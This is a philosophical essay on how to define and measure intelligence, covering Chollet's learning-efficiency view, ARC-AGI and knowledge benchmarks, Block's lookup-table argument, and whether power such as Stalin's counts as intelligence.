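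### Why Chollet uses human tasks

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't favor any species. Chollet thinks this is a mistake, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to talk about general fitness. But the fittest person alive couldn't survive on the surface of Venus, because fitness is general only across the kinds of things human bodies do.

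He argues that human thinking is specialized in the same way. People are good at finding a short route that visits a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People also handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

The No Free Lunch theorem gives a mathematical reason to expect specialization. All problem-solving methods do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so one method can be better than another only if some problems matter more. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple problems, while Chollet gives more weight to problems that people care about.

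I think Chollet's measure is better than the universal measure for comparing people with AI. Leike and Hutter showed how much a universal score can depend on the choice of reference machine, so the universal measure also involves a choice, and one that is harder to see. However, Chollet's measure doesn't count learning outside human interests. An AI system that scores higher than people on it is better at learning the kinds of things people learn, but not necessarily more intelligent in every sense.

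### Whether limited resources belong in the definition

Chollet's formula counts information, but a learner also uses time, energy and computing power. Several definitions of intelligence take limited resources into account. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines it as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources."

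The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, measures how small a share of all possible outcomes would be at least as good as the one a mind achieved. Hitting a one-in-a-million target counts as 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. He then suggests dividing the number of bits by the resources used. Although no engineer can build a butterfly, he calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms.

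Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong." If every real agent has limited resources, there is no need to mention the limits. If a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person, and argue that we wouldn't call it more intelligent than us just because its brain is far smaller.

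The rat is a good argument against dividing by resources, and Yudkowsky soon gave up on a precise ratio. After the economist Robin Hanson objected that the division made little sense, Yudkowsky agreed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that it was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, their ratios are equal, but the second has hit a target about a trillion times smaller. He suggested that we might have to settle for ranking minds by which does better with the same resources.

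But ignoring resources also gives strange results. With unlimited computing power, a program that tries every possible answer can solve any puzzle whose answers it can check, and few people would call that intelligent. The most sensible solution is to state resource limits as conditions of the test, as the definition of capability does. The rat and the person then tie if they do equally well in the same time, and anyone interested in how efficient their brains are can measure that separately.

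The two sides are closer on learning from data. Legg and Hutter accept that fast learners score higher on their measure, and say we could call such agents "data efficient". They reject only the idea that using less computing power makes an agent more intelligent.

### ARC-AGI and GPT-6 Astra

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the first ARC-AGI test, then called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and applies it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

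The tasks use no words or learned symbols. They assume only what some psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding that people seem to be born with. It includes the expectation that objects persist and a sense of small numbers and simple geometry.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a competition to solve it and that the best entry scored 24%.

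ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and then reach it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, reports that it set a human baseline by recruiting about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Leaving out those who didn't finish probably makes the baseline harder to beat.

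Counting actions brings the test close to Chollet's definition, because each action gives the player more experience of the game, and a player who needs fewer actions has learned more from each one.

Leading AI models could hardly play the games at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

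In the standard harness, which gave the lower score, Astra could carry only the notes it wrote from one request to the next. The other harness also kept Astra's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that Astra could continue them. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already found that these two changes tripled scores on the public games.

ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness puts models from different companies under the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, though, because a person playing a game remembers what she was just thinking and doesn't have to start each turn with only her notes.

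Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run at its highest effort setting with its reasoning kept. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to still need more actions than people even when it could finish the games, but found that the best models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

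Astra was much less efficient in its use of other resources. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. ARC Prize estimates that in a 90-minute session of around nine games, a person's brain uses energy that would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity.

These results weaken one objection to the claim that current systems are AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the version of that claim based on current systems outperforming a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up only under definitions based on performance. Definitions based on learning efficiency didn't support it, partly because of the 24% score on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone who still rejects the claim on grounds of learning efficiency can no longer use that score as an example.

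ARC Prize doesn't say that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system had this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Learning to manage a team or raise a child is not like that. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, but weaker evidence about how it would learn those skills.

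### Evolution and the internet

The action count starts when the game does. Before that, Astra had trained on an enormous amount of material. The human players had lived for years in a world full of games and puzzles, and they were also the product of billions of years of evolution. How much of this should a measure of learning efficiency include?

Chollet treats what evolution gave us as priors, so it counts, but he thinks the amount is modest. Evolution can pass on information only through genes, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold less than a gigabyte. Most of our core knowledge is old enough that we share it with other primates. The length of evolution's history is therefore a poor guide to how much a newborn knows.

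Training on the internet counts against a model in Chollet's formula because the denominator includes both priors and experience. What the model learned counts as priors if we start with the trained model and as experience if we start with the untrained network. But only information relevant to the task counts, so the size of the training data is a poor guide to how much it counts against the model. Millions of pages about cooking and football may do very little to help a model with an unfamiliar grid game.

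A harder problem is separating what a model knows from how well it learns. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world from built-in strategies for learning. He says we should control for the knowledge, but that the strategies *are* intelligence. If evolution made people good learners, this counts in their favor, and to be consistent, we should treat a model the same way. Training may have taught it facts that help with a task, which should count against it, but may also have made it a better learner, which should count for it. Nobody knows how to separate the two inside a large network, and Chollet admits that the boundary is blurred even in people.

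A long and expensive training history shows that the process that produced the model needed a lot of data, but it doesn't show that the trained model is a poor learner. Someone who says that children learn language from far less text than AI needs is comparing the child with that process. They can be right even if Astra, once trained, learns new games faster than people.

### The slow learner who becomes a master

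Suppose one surgeon needed five years to master an operation and another needed fifteen. They are now equally good at this operation and everything else, including learning new techniques. A patient has no reason to prefer the first surgeon. Most people would also hesitate to call her more intelligent, although she may have been when they were students.

In a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest that his definition should give slightly more weight to success at tasks, partly because this is closer to how we use the word "intelligent" for human experts.

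Chollet can accept much of this. He says that skill is the right thing to measure when we only want the task done, and he doesn't deny that a slow learner's skill is real, only that it is intelligence. But his formula gives an odd result if we apply it to people as they are today. An adult who can already read gets no credit for reading, because she has nothing left to learn, while a child who is still sounding out words gets some.

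Amnesia is a more difficult case for Chollet. A mathematician who can no longer form lasting memories might still solve new problems within an afternoon. She will never acquire another skill in the ordinary sense, yet it would be strange to say she had lost her intelligence. He could reply that working out a new problem is a brief kind of learning. That seems right, but it broadens learning to include most of what other people call reasoning.

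Learning efficiency matters most when the work will change. Suppose two surgeons perform an operation equally well, but one took five years to learn it and the other took fifteen. A hospital that needs the operation done next week should hire on skill, so either surgeon will do. If it expects to replace the technique every year, it should consider how quickly each surgeon learns now, which their past training times may no longer predict.

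## Intelligence as knowledge and recall

In 1921, Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", which includes both how easily a person learns and what she has already learned. A slow learner's knowledge therefore counts as part of her intelligence, which it does not under Chollet's measure.

Legg and Hutter object that a library contains a lot of knowledge, and the internet even more, but neither is intelligent. They suggest that Henmon's definition reflects a time before computers could store so much. In 1921, only a person could answer questions on many subjects. They conclude that information is only data until someone or something can use it for a number of purposes.

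This deals with the library, but it also means we have to measure how well the information is used. When we call a person knowledgeable, we usually mean that she knows many facts, across many subjects, recalls them reliably, and can apply them to new problems. These traits occur together in most people, but libraries, software and a few people with unusual memories have some without the others.

| | Amount stored | Subjects covered | Recall | Use on new problems |
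|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large library | Millions of books | Nearly all | None without a reader | None |
| Traditional search engine | Billions of pages | Nearly all | Fast, but returns false pages with true ones | None without a searcher |
| Solomon Shereshevsky | Long lists, for many years | Ordinary | Almost perfect | Uneven |
| Borges's Funes | Everything he ever perceived | One life and a few books | Perfect | Poor |

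Shereshevsky was a Russian journalist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for about thirty years, starting in the 1920s. He could repeat long lists of words or digits, and he could still recall them when Luria tested him without warning about fifteen years later. Luria once gave him a table of numbers whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, and so on. Shereshevsky memorized it as a picture and didn't notice the pattern, which would have saved him nearly all the work. He also had trouble with poetry and metaphor because each word called up its own vivid image.

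Jorge Luis Borges imagined a more extreme case in his 1942 story *Funes the Memorious*. After a fall from a horse, Ireneo Funes remembers everything. He gives each number its own name, so that 7,013 is "Máximo Pérez" and 7,014 is "The Railroad". The names don't show hundreds or tens, so they are useless for arithmetic. It also bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 is called by the same name when seen from the front at 3:15. The narrator suspects that Funes can't really think, because thinking requires forgetting differences.

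Both the real man and the fictional character recalled far more than the people around them but missed things those people would have seen. This makes it hard to believe that intelligence is only storing and recalling facts. Two cases, one of them fictional, don't prove that a good memory harms reasoning, and people with better memories tend to reason better.

### The case for knowledge

The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in the late 1980s that a system's competence comes mainly from the specific things it knows, and less from how it reasons. This would make crystallized intelligence more important than fluid intelligence.

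*Expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, provided some evidence for treating intelligence as knowledge. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, recommended treatments for serious infections. Its reasoning was little more than following chains of if-then rules, but it had several hundred of them. In 1979 a group of specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

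These programs failed badly outside their subject. Lenat joked that a medical program told about a rusty car might diagnose measles. He and Feigenbaum thought the solution was more knowledge, especially broader knowledge, so that a program in an unfamiliar situation could fall back on common sense or find an analogy in a distant field. In 1984 Lenat had begun Cyc, a project to type in common sense by hand. Decades of work didn't produce the general intelligence he hoped for, and language models later got much of the same breadth of knowledge by training on text.

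Studies of human experts also support the case for knowledge. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Later studies found that masters keep an advantage on random boards, but a much smaller one. The master did better on real positions because he had learned to recognize thousands of common groups of pieces, not because he had a better memory in general. Simon estimated that a master knows about 50,000 such groups.

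Knowledge is a large part of what makes an expert. But Lenat and Feigenbaum counted methods and rules of thumb as knowledge too, and a chess master's patterns are useful because they come with ideas about what to play. If knowledge includes knowing how to solve problems, the claim that competence comes from knowledge is hardly surprising, and it gives little support to a measure that only tests recall of facts.

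### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of expert knowledge for AI systems is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in early 2025. It has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, each with a definite answer. Specialists wrote them to be hard to look up. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

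The best model in the original paper scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. This is a large improvement, but the two scores are hard to compare directly. The early models worked without tools, and the test's makers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the low starting score was partly a result of the test's design.

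No one person could come close to 74%, because hardly anyone specializes in more than one or two of the subjects. If intelligence were breadth of expert knowledge, the exam would show that the model is more intelligent than any one person.

But it doesn't test only knowledge. Some questions need a fact that few people know, and others need a long calculation from facts that any graduate student knows. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page from the testing company Artificial Analysis describes HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. A model could score 50% on such a test by getting every knowledge question right and every reasoning question wrong, or the other way round.

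Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, kept such abilities apart. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and gave up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. Four of them bear on knowledge and its use:

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what is stored | 4 | 4 |
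| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |

The knowledge questions cover what a well-educated adult should know, so GPT-4 had little room to improve. Even so, GPT-5 met one half of Henmon's definition much better than the other. It possessed an enormous amount of knowledge but had no lasting capacity for more once its training ended. It could use new information within a conversation but couldn't retain it the way a person remembers last week's meeting.

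### Recall and confident errors

A model that doesn't know an answer may make one up, an error that AI researchers call a *hallucination*. Ordinary tests encourage this because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that makes guessing costly. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have to answer without tools. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is wrong. The score is:

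100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and a partial answer or "I don't know" scores zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. To do well, a model has to recall facts correctly and abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong.

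Most models did badly in November 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% of the questions right, more than any other model. But when GPT-5 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong and scored around −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the highest score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

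By October 2026 the top score was 54, on a revised version that dropped questions most models had come to answer easily. Figures from Artificial Analysis imply that the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right but 22% wrong, and scored 46.

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon's answers were more reliable. Someone who can check each answer may prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who can't should prefer Carbon. Carbon scores higher because Jackson and colleagues chose to deduct as much for an error as they award for a correct answer. If they deducted only a quarter of a point per error, Fable 5.1 would win by about 62 to 57.

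Declining to guess doesn't depend on knowing a lot. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, but gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for Arabic and English, plots knowledge against the tendency to abstain on another factual test. All six Jais 3 models, whatever their size, mostly abstained when they couldn't answer correctly. Two of the three leading models in the comparison nearly always guessed. A test of knowledge should therefore report both accuracy and abstention, as these do.

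### What tools change

A model that can search the web doesn't need to have memorized the heating value of coal coke. Asking it for that value tests whether it can find a good source and read it correctly, much as an open-book exam does for a person. The test is still fair, but the score no longer measures how much the model has memorized.

Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters when a model can search, because the model has to understand the question before it can search for the answer. If it doesn't recognize an acronym, it may search for the wrong thing. It also has to realize that it needs to search, and if it is confident in a wrong answer, it may never do so.

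Stored knowledge may matter less in future models, though. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), called it wasteful to make models memorize the internet. He said it is hard to teach models to think without also teaching them facts, because the two are "entangled" in the training text. If developers learn to separate them, a small model with little stored knowledge could reason well and look up the facts it needs. An intelligence measure based on unaided recall would underrate such a model if it solved problems as well as a larger one.

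### Why models that knew so much discovered so little

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models had memorized almost everything people had written but hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice, for example, that two different things cause the same symptom and that this suggests a cure.

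People have made discoveries in this way. In 1988 Don Swanson, an information scientist, compared research on migraine with research on magnesium. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, but he found eleven indirect links between them and proposed that magnesium deficiency might play a part in migraine. He found the connection in published work, without running a new experiment.

Amodei said he didn't really have an answer, though he suggested that the models had enough knowledge but not yet the skill to put it together. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries, but nobody had asked them. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), Cowen was less sure, and reported that Patel had still received no good answers.

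Patel raised the question again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, with the writer Scott Alexander and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Alexander replied that people miss such connections too. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few notice that they share an old root meaning luck until someone points it out. No one could check every pair of facts, because a million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and considering one pair every second would take about 16,000 years. Alexander thinks discoverers succeed because they have good rules of thumb about which pairs to consider.

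Patel wasn't satisfied and pointed to the anthropologist David Anthony, who used shared words for things like wheels and carts to argue that many peoples of Europe and India inherited their languages from a common source. Genetic evidence supported Anthony about a decade later. Alexander answered that Anthony had thought about the subject for years, and that remembering the facts was only a small part of that work.

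Kokotajlo's explanation was that nobody had trained the models to do this. A model that learns to predict human text gets little reward for noticing something no human has written. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern added that models stop learning when training ends and stop thinking when they finish a request, whereas a person's mind wanders and sometimes finds a connection between distant ideas. He proposed a program that repeatedly picks two stored ideas at random, has one model look for a link and another judge the result, and saves the good ones. He guessed that this might multiply costs by up to twenty, since nearly all pairs would produce nothing useful.

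The premise of Patel's question is out of date. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* episode (2026), Patel said AI had made the kind of connection he'd asked for when it disproved a conjecture about distances between points. He admitted he was "totally moving the goalpost". His new tests were whether AI can come up with interesting problems and with new concepts that unite whole fields. Those are harder to judge, since even mathematicians took decades to recognize the value of Évariste Galois's work on symmetry.

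*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery up to August. METR found a sharp rise in reports of software security flaws. The project behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. At least 15 of the 36 showed some sign of AI involvement. METR also found a likely acceleration in mathematics but no clear one in improving algorithms. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. METR mentions one possible explanation, which is that developers used to train models only on human text and now also train them on tasks with checkable results.

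This fits Amodei's and Kokotajlo's answers better than Gwern's, because the discoveries came from models that don't daydream or keep learning after training. It also counts against treating knowledge as intelligence. The models of 2023 already contained a vast number of facts, and the jump from 0 to 7 in Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning scores suggests that the biggest change since then was in how well models could use them. Knowledge still matters, though, because a system with both general intelligence and all of human knowledge in memory could make connections that no person could, as Patel himself had pointed out.

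### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue that it matters whether a system works out its answers or has them stored, even if the answers are always good. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A typed conversation of limited length, say an hour, can go in only a finite number of ways.
2. In principle, then, a team of programmers could write down a sensible reply for every possible point in every such conversation.
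3. A machine with this table could find the conversation so far and print the stored reply. It would seem as intelligent as a person for the whole hour.
4. The machine isn't intelligent. Block compared its intelligence to a toaster's. Any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers.
5. So the ability to give sensible replies isn't enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a system produces them.

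The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Block supports by describing the machine and relying on the reader to agree. Most people do, but a reader can disagree. Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by how well it achieves goals, so they would have to give a large enough table a high score. They could add that the table fails when the hour is up, whereas a person can keep talking. Block would answer that the table can be made longer, since human lives are also finite.

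In 2026 the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the table to argue against Chen and colleagues, who had argued in *Nature* that current AI is generally intelligent because we judge people by their behavior and should judge machines the same way. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Maudlin replied that when we judge people, we also rely on knowing that they are human and that nobody is feeding them the answers. He compared this to buying fruit, where a glance is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that someone has been filling shops with convincing fakes. In the same way, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should make us more careful about what we infer from its answers.

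This is a good point about evidence, and it is also why a high IQ score means less for Sanghi and Dowe's program than for a person. But it doesn't show that language models lack intelligence. After a more careful look, we could conclude that they have it or that they don't, depending on what else we find out.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that statistical text prediction fully explains a language model's answers, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. But prediction is the task developers trained the network to do, and knowing the task doesn't explain how the network correctly predicts the last line of a new proof. It might have to do something very much like reasoning. Vannacci would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behavior. By that standard, people would no longer count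 as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

### Size, compression and novelty

The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build the table. A couple of minutes of conversation contains about 1,000 letters. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible passages of that length, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

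Maudlin calls this true but beside the point. Block wanted to show that a system can give good answers without being intelligent, and his example can show that even if the machine is impossible. Maudlin is right that size doesn't matter for defining intelligence, but it matters a lot when we treat good answers as evidence of intelligence. If no table can fit in the universe, then a system that does well in long, unrestricted conversations isn't using one. Maudlin cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being that big. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen and colleagues disagree about.

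A system too small to store every answer has to derive many of them from something shorter. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries, but the multiplication method children learn at school fits on a page and works for numbers of any length. Funes's names for numbers are like the table. Someone who knows the method has noticed what the entries have in common, and this kind of compression is a large part of what we mean by understanding.

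But compression isn't enough for intelligence either. A pocket calculator uses one short method, which somebody else found, and it can't find another. The compression reply is strongest for a system that learns many methods for itself and chooses between them, as a large language model does to some extent.

Novelty helps to separate stored answers from worked-out ones. If a model solves a problem written after its training ended, it can't have memorized that exact answer, although it may have memorized a very similar one. If it solves a problem that no one had solved before, no one could have given it the answer. This rules out a lookup table in practice, but not a blind search through millions of possible answers. No problem is new to Block's table, because the programmers have already covered every case.

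These replies don't refute Block's claim about what the word "intelligent" means, but they make it much less useful as an objection to any real system. The process a real system uses matters mainly because it affects how the system will do on new problems. A student who has memorized last year's exam and one who understands the subject may both get full marks on it, but they will do very differently on this year's.

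### Comparing processes

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, hold that intelligence *is* the process of trying, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. They distinguish three ways a machine can match a person. *Weak equivalence* means that the two give the same outputs. *Hard equivalence* means that they run the same algorithm on the same basic design, which is too strict a standard for comparing a brain with a computer. They propose a standard in between, *strong equivalence*, in which the processes share seven features even if they work differently inside.

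A solver with all seven qualities tries several approaches and revises them, returns to a problem over time, and tolerates not knowing. It changes course when the material doesn't fit its plan, judges which problems are worth solving, answers other people's objections, and is changed by the work.

One example of weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than models built for the purpose. But it often still predicts the choices people made with the original instructions when those instructions are removed or made misleading. People use the instructions to decide, so Centaur must reach the same choices in some other way.

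Richardson and colleagues then rate nine kinds of AI agent on the seven features. They judge that coding agents really do try alternatives and respond to feedback, for example when their code fails a test, but only appear to tolerate uncertainty, since they mostly guess when a request is unclear. No agent in their survey decides for itself which problem is worth solving, because a person always sets the objective.

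To replace such judgments with measurements, Richardson and colleagues propose *process audits* that testers could give to both people and machines. In one, the tester poses a problem without enough information for a single answer and checks whether the solver notices. In another, the tester adds information halfway through and checks whether the solver changes its approach. In a third, the tester disputes the solver's answer to see whether it addresses the objection or just gives in. In the last, the tester removes the solver's notes and later gives it a similar problem to see what it has learned. Richardson and colleagues haven't yet run these audits, but they cite a study by Rmus and colleagues in which measures of process could distinguish people from AI agents on tasks where both did equally well.

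The audits would improve a test of knowledge, because a lookup table or a well-prepared guesser could pass an ordinary exam but fail to notice that a question has no answer. As a definition, the proposal has odd results. Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher because it used a fuller process. A mathematician who saw the solution at once would then score below a colleague who struggled for a month and got it wrong.

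The standard also seems stricter for machines than for other solvers. Richardson and colleagues don't count an agent's return to earlier work if it relies on notes it reads back. But their biological examples of the same feature include trails built up over time, which animals also leave outside their bodies. Human scientists keep notebooks, and if a notebook can be part of a scientist's process, an agent's notes should be able to count as part of its own.

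## The objection that power is not intelligence

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel says these leaders are obviously competent and clever, but he accepted that he had more or less defined power. He wrote that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

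Stalin makes a good test case because hardly anyone has had more power. In its episode with his biographer Stephen Kotkin, the Dwarkesh Podcast describes him as holding the power of life and death over everyone across 11 time zones. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains.
2. Stalin could achieve his goals across a wider range of domains than anyone else in history. He could start a war, deport a whole people or end the run of an opera he disliked.
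3. So Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.
4. But he wasn't, so the definition is wrong.

The definition is ambiguous because "ability" has two meanings. A concert pianist on a plane with no piano can't play in one sense, but in another she can play very well, and the passenger next to her, who has never had a lesson, can't. If "ability" means skill, the definition is reasonable, but nobody has shown that Stalin had more skill than anyone else. If it also covers whatever a person's position lets him do, then Stalin's ability was enormous, but the definition describes power.

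Sternberg's definition of successful intelligence, as skill in getting what you want from life, invites the same objection. Sternberg is right to define it as a skill, but a researcher would naturally measure that skill by how much people had got of what they wanted, and Stalin would score very well. In an interview with Big Think, Sternberg added that wanting to be an axe murderer wouldn't count. This would presumably exclude Stalin too, but only because of what he wanted, and a kindly king who inherited his throne would still get a high score.

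In *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2019), Sternberg refers to achieving one's goals "to the extent possible". This qualification is an improvement, because a prisoner who gets nearly everything a prisoner could get may show more skill than a king who gets half of what a king could. But to apply it, we would have to know what was possible for each of them.

### The computational part

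John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." This definition covers working out which rival to promote, but leaves out armies and the police force that could arrest him.

McCarthy's definition gives sensible answers in easy cases. Richard Trevithick, another of Patel's examples, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Under this definition, neither Trevithick's poverty nor Stalin's army affects how intelligent we judge each man to be.

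It is less clear how to count thinking that other people do for you. A ruler's planning ministry does a lot of computation that helps him achieve his goals. In 2008, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's work described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since you can buy a phone that smart engineers designed instead of designing one yourself. If hired thinking counted as the employer's own intelligence, anyone could become more intelligent by hiring staff. It makes more sense to treat the ministry as one of the ruler's resources, or to assess the ruler and ministry together as an organization.

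McCarthy also admitted that we can't yet say in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent. We can use his definition to decide what to leave out when we judge Stalin's intelligence, but not to measure what remains.

### Putting a different mind in the same position

One way to separate a person's intelligence from their position is to imagine someone else in that position. In 1931 Stalin's government began a canal between the White Sea and the Baltic, and more than 100,000 prisoners dug it in under two years. If an ordinary engineer had taken Stalin's place that year, and everyone had obeyed him as they obeyed Stalin, he could have had the canal built too. He might have had a better one, because the finished canal was too shallow for most seagoing ships.

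Something like this swap happens whenever a president leaves office. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and that a president has a lot of power because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Most of that authority stays with the office. An outgoing American president loses command of the armed forces at noon on inauguration day without becoming any less intelligent.

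Games often have a swap test built in. Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong intuitions about power because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. The games can reward it because players start from roughly equal positions. Duplicate bridge goes further by giving players at several tables the same hands and scoring each pair against others who held the same cards. A pair with terrible cards can therefore win by losing fewer points than the other pairs did with them.

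Outside games, it is hard to separate the effects of a person's position from those of their mind. The engineer in Stalin's office doesn't know which of his colleagues is plotting against him, and he may not last a month. Giving him Stalin's memories would give him knowledge that was part of Stalin's ability, but without them he would be tested on a job he has had no time to learn. The fairest version of the test would give every newcomer the same briefing, the same time to prepare and the same goal. The goal matters because if an engineer leaves Stalin's canal unbuilt rather than use prisoners, that doesn't show he was unable to build it.

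The result also depends on the position. The engineer might do better than Stalin at planning canals and much worse at keeping power within the party. A single swap shows which mind is better suited to one job, so a test of general intelligence needs many different positions.

### Many environments

Stalin controlled industry, war, farming and the arts, but he got his way in nearly all of them by the same method, giving orders to people who were afraid to refuse. He did worse when the result didn't depend on obedience. He backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and promised enormous harvests that never came. In 1941 he dismissed repeated warnings of an attack before Germany invaded.

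Legg and Hutter's formula excludes authority more strictly than their informal wording does, because it gives every agent the same possible actions. If governing the Soviet Union were one of the environments, every agent would be tested in it with the same police and army. Stalin would also be tested in environments where he had no authority, such as the Two Coins game or life as a prisoner.

A program that simulated the Soviet Union would be extremely long, so this environment would have almost no weight in the total. Someone who thinks governing matters more than guessing coin flips could reasonably change the weights. Even then, Stalin would score well only by governing better than other agents would from the same office. Patel's objection therefore succeeds against the short definition he gave, but not against the formula behind it.

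### What a rise to power shows

Stalin's rise to power is better evidence of his intelligence than anything he did once he had it. Nicholas II, who ruled Russia until 1917, inherited his position, but Stalin was a shoemaker's son from Georgia who had to defeat better-known rivals. At least some of his success surely came from intelligence.

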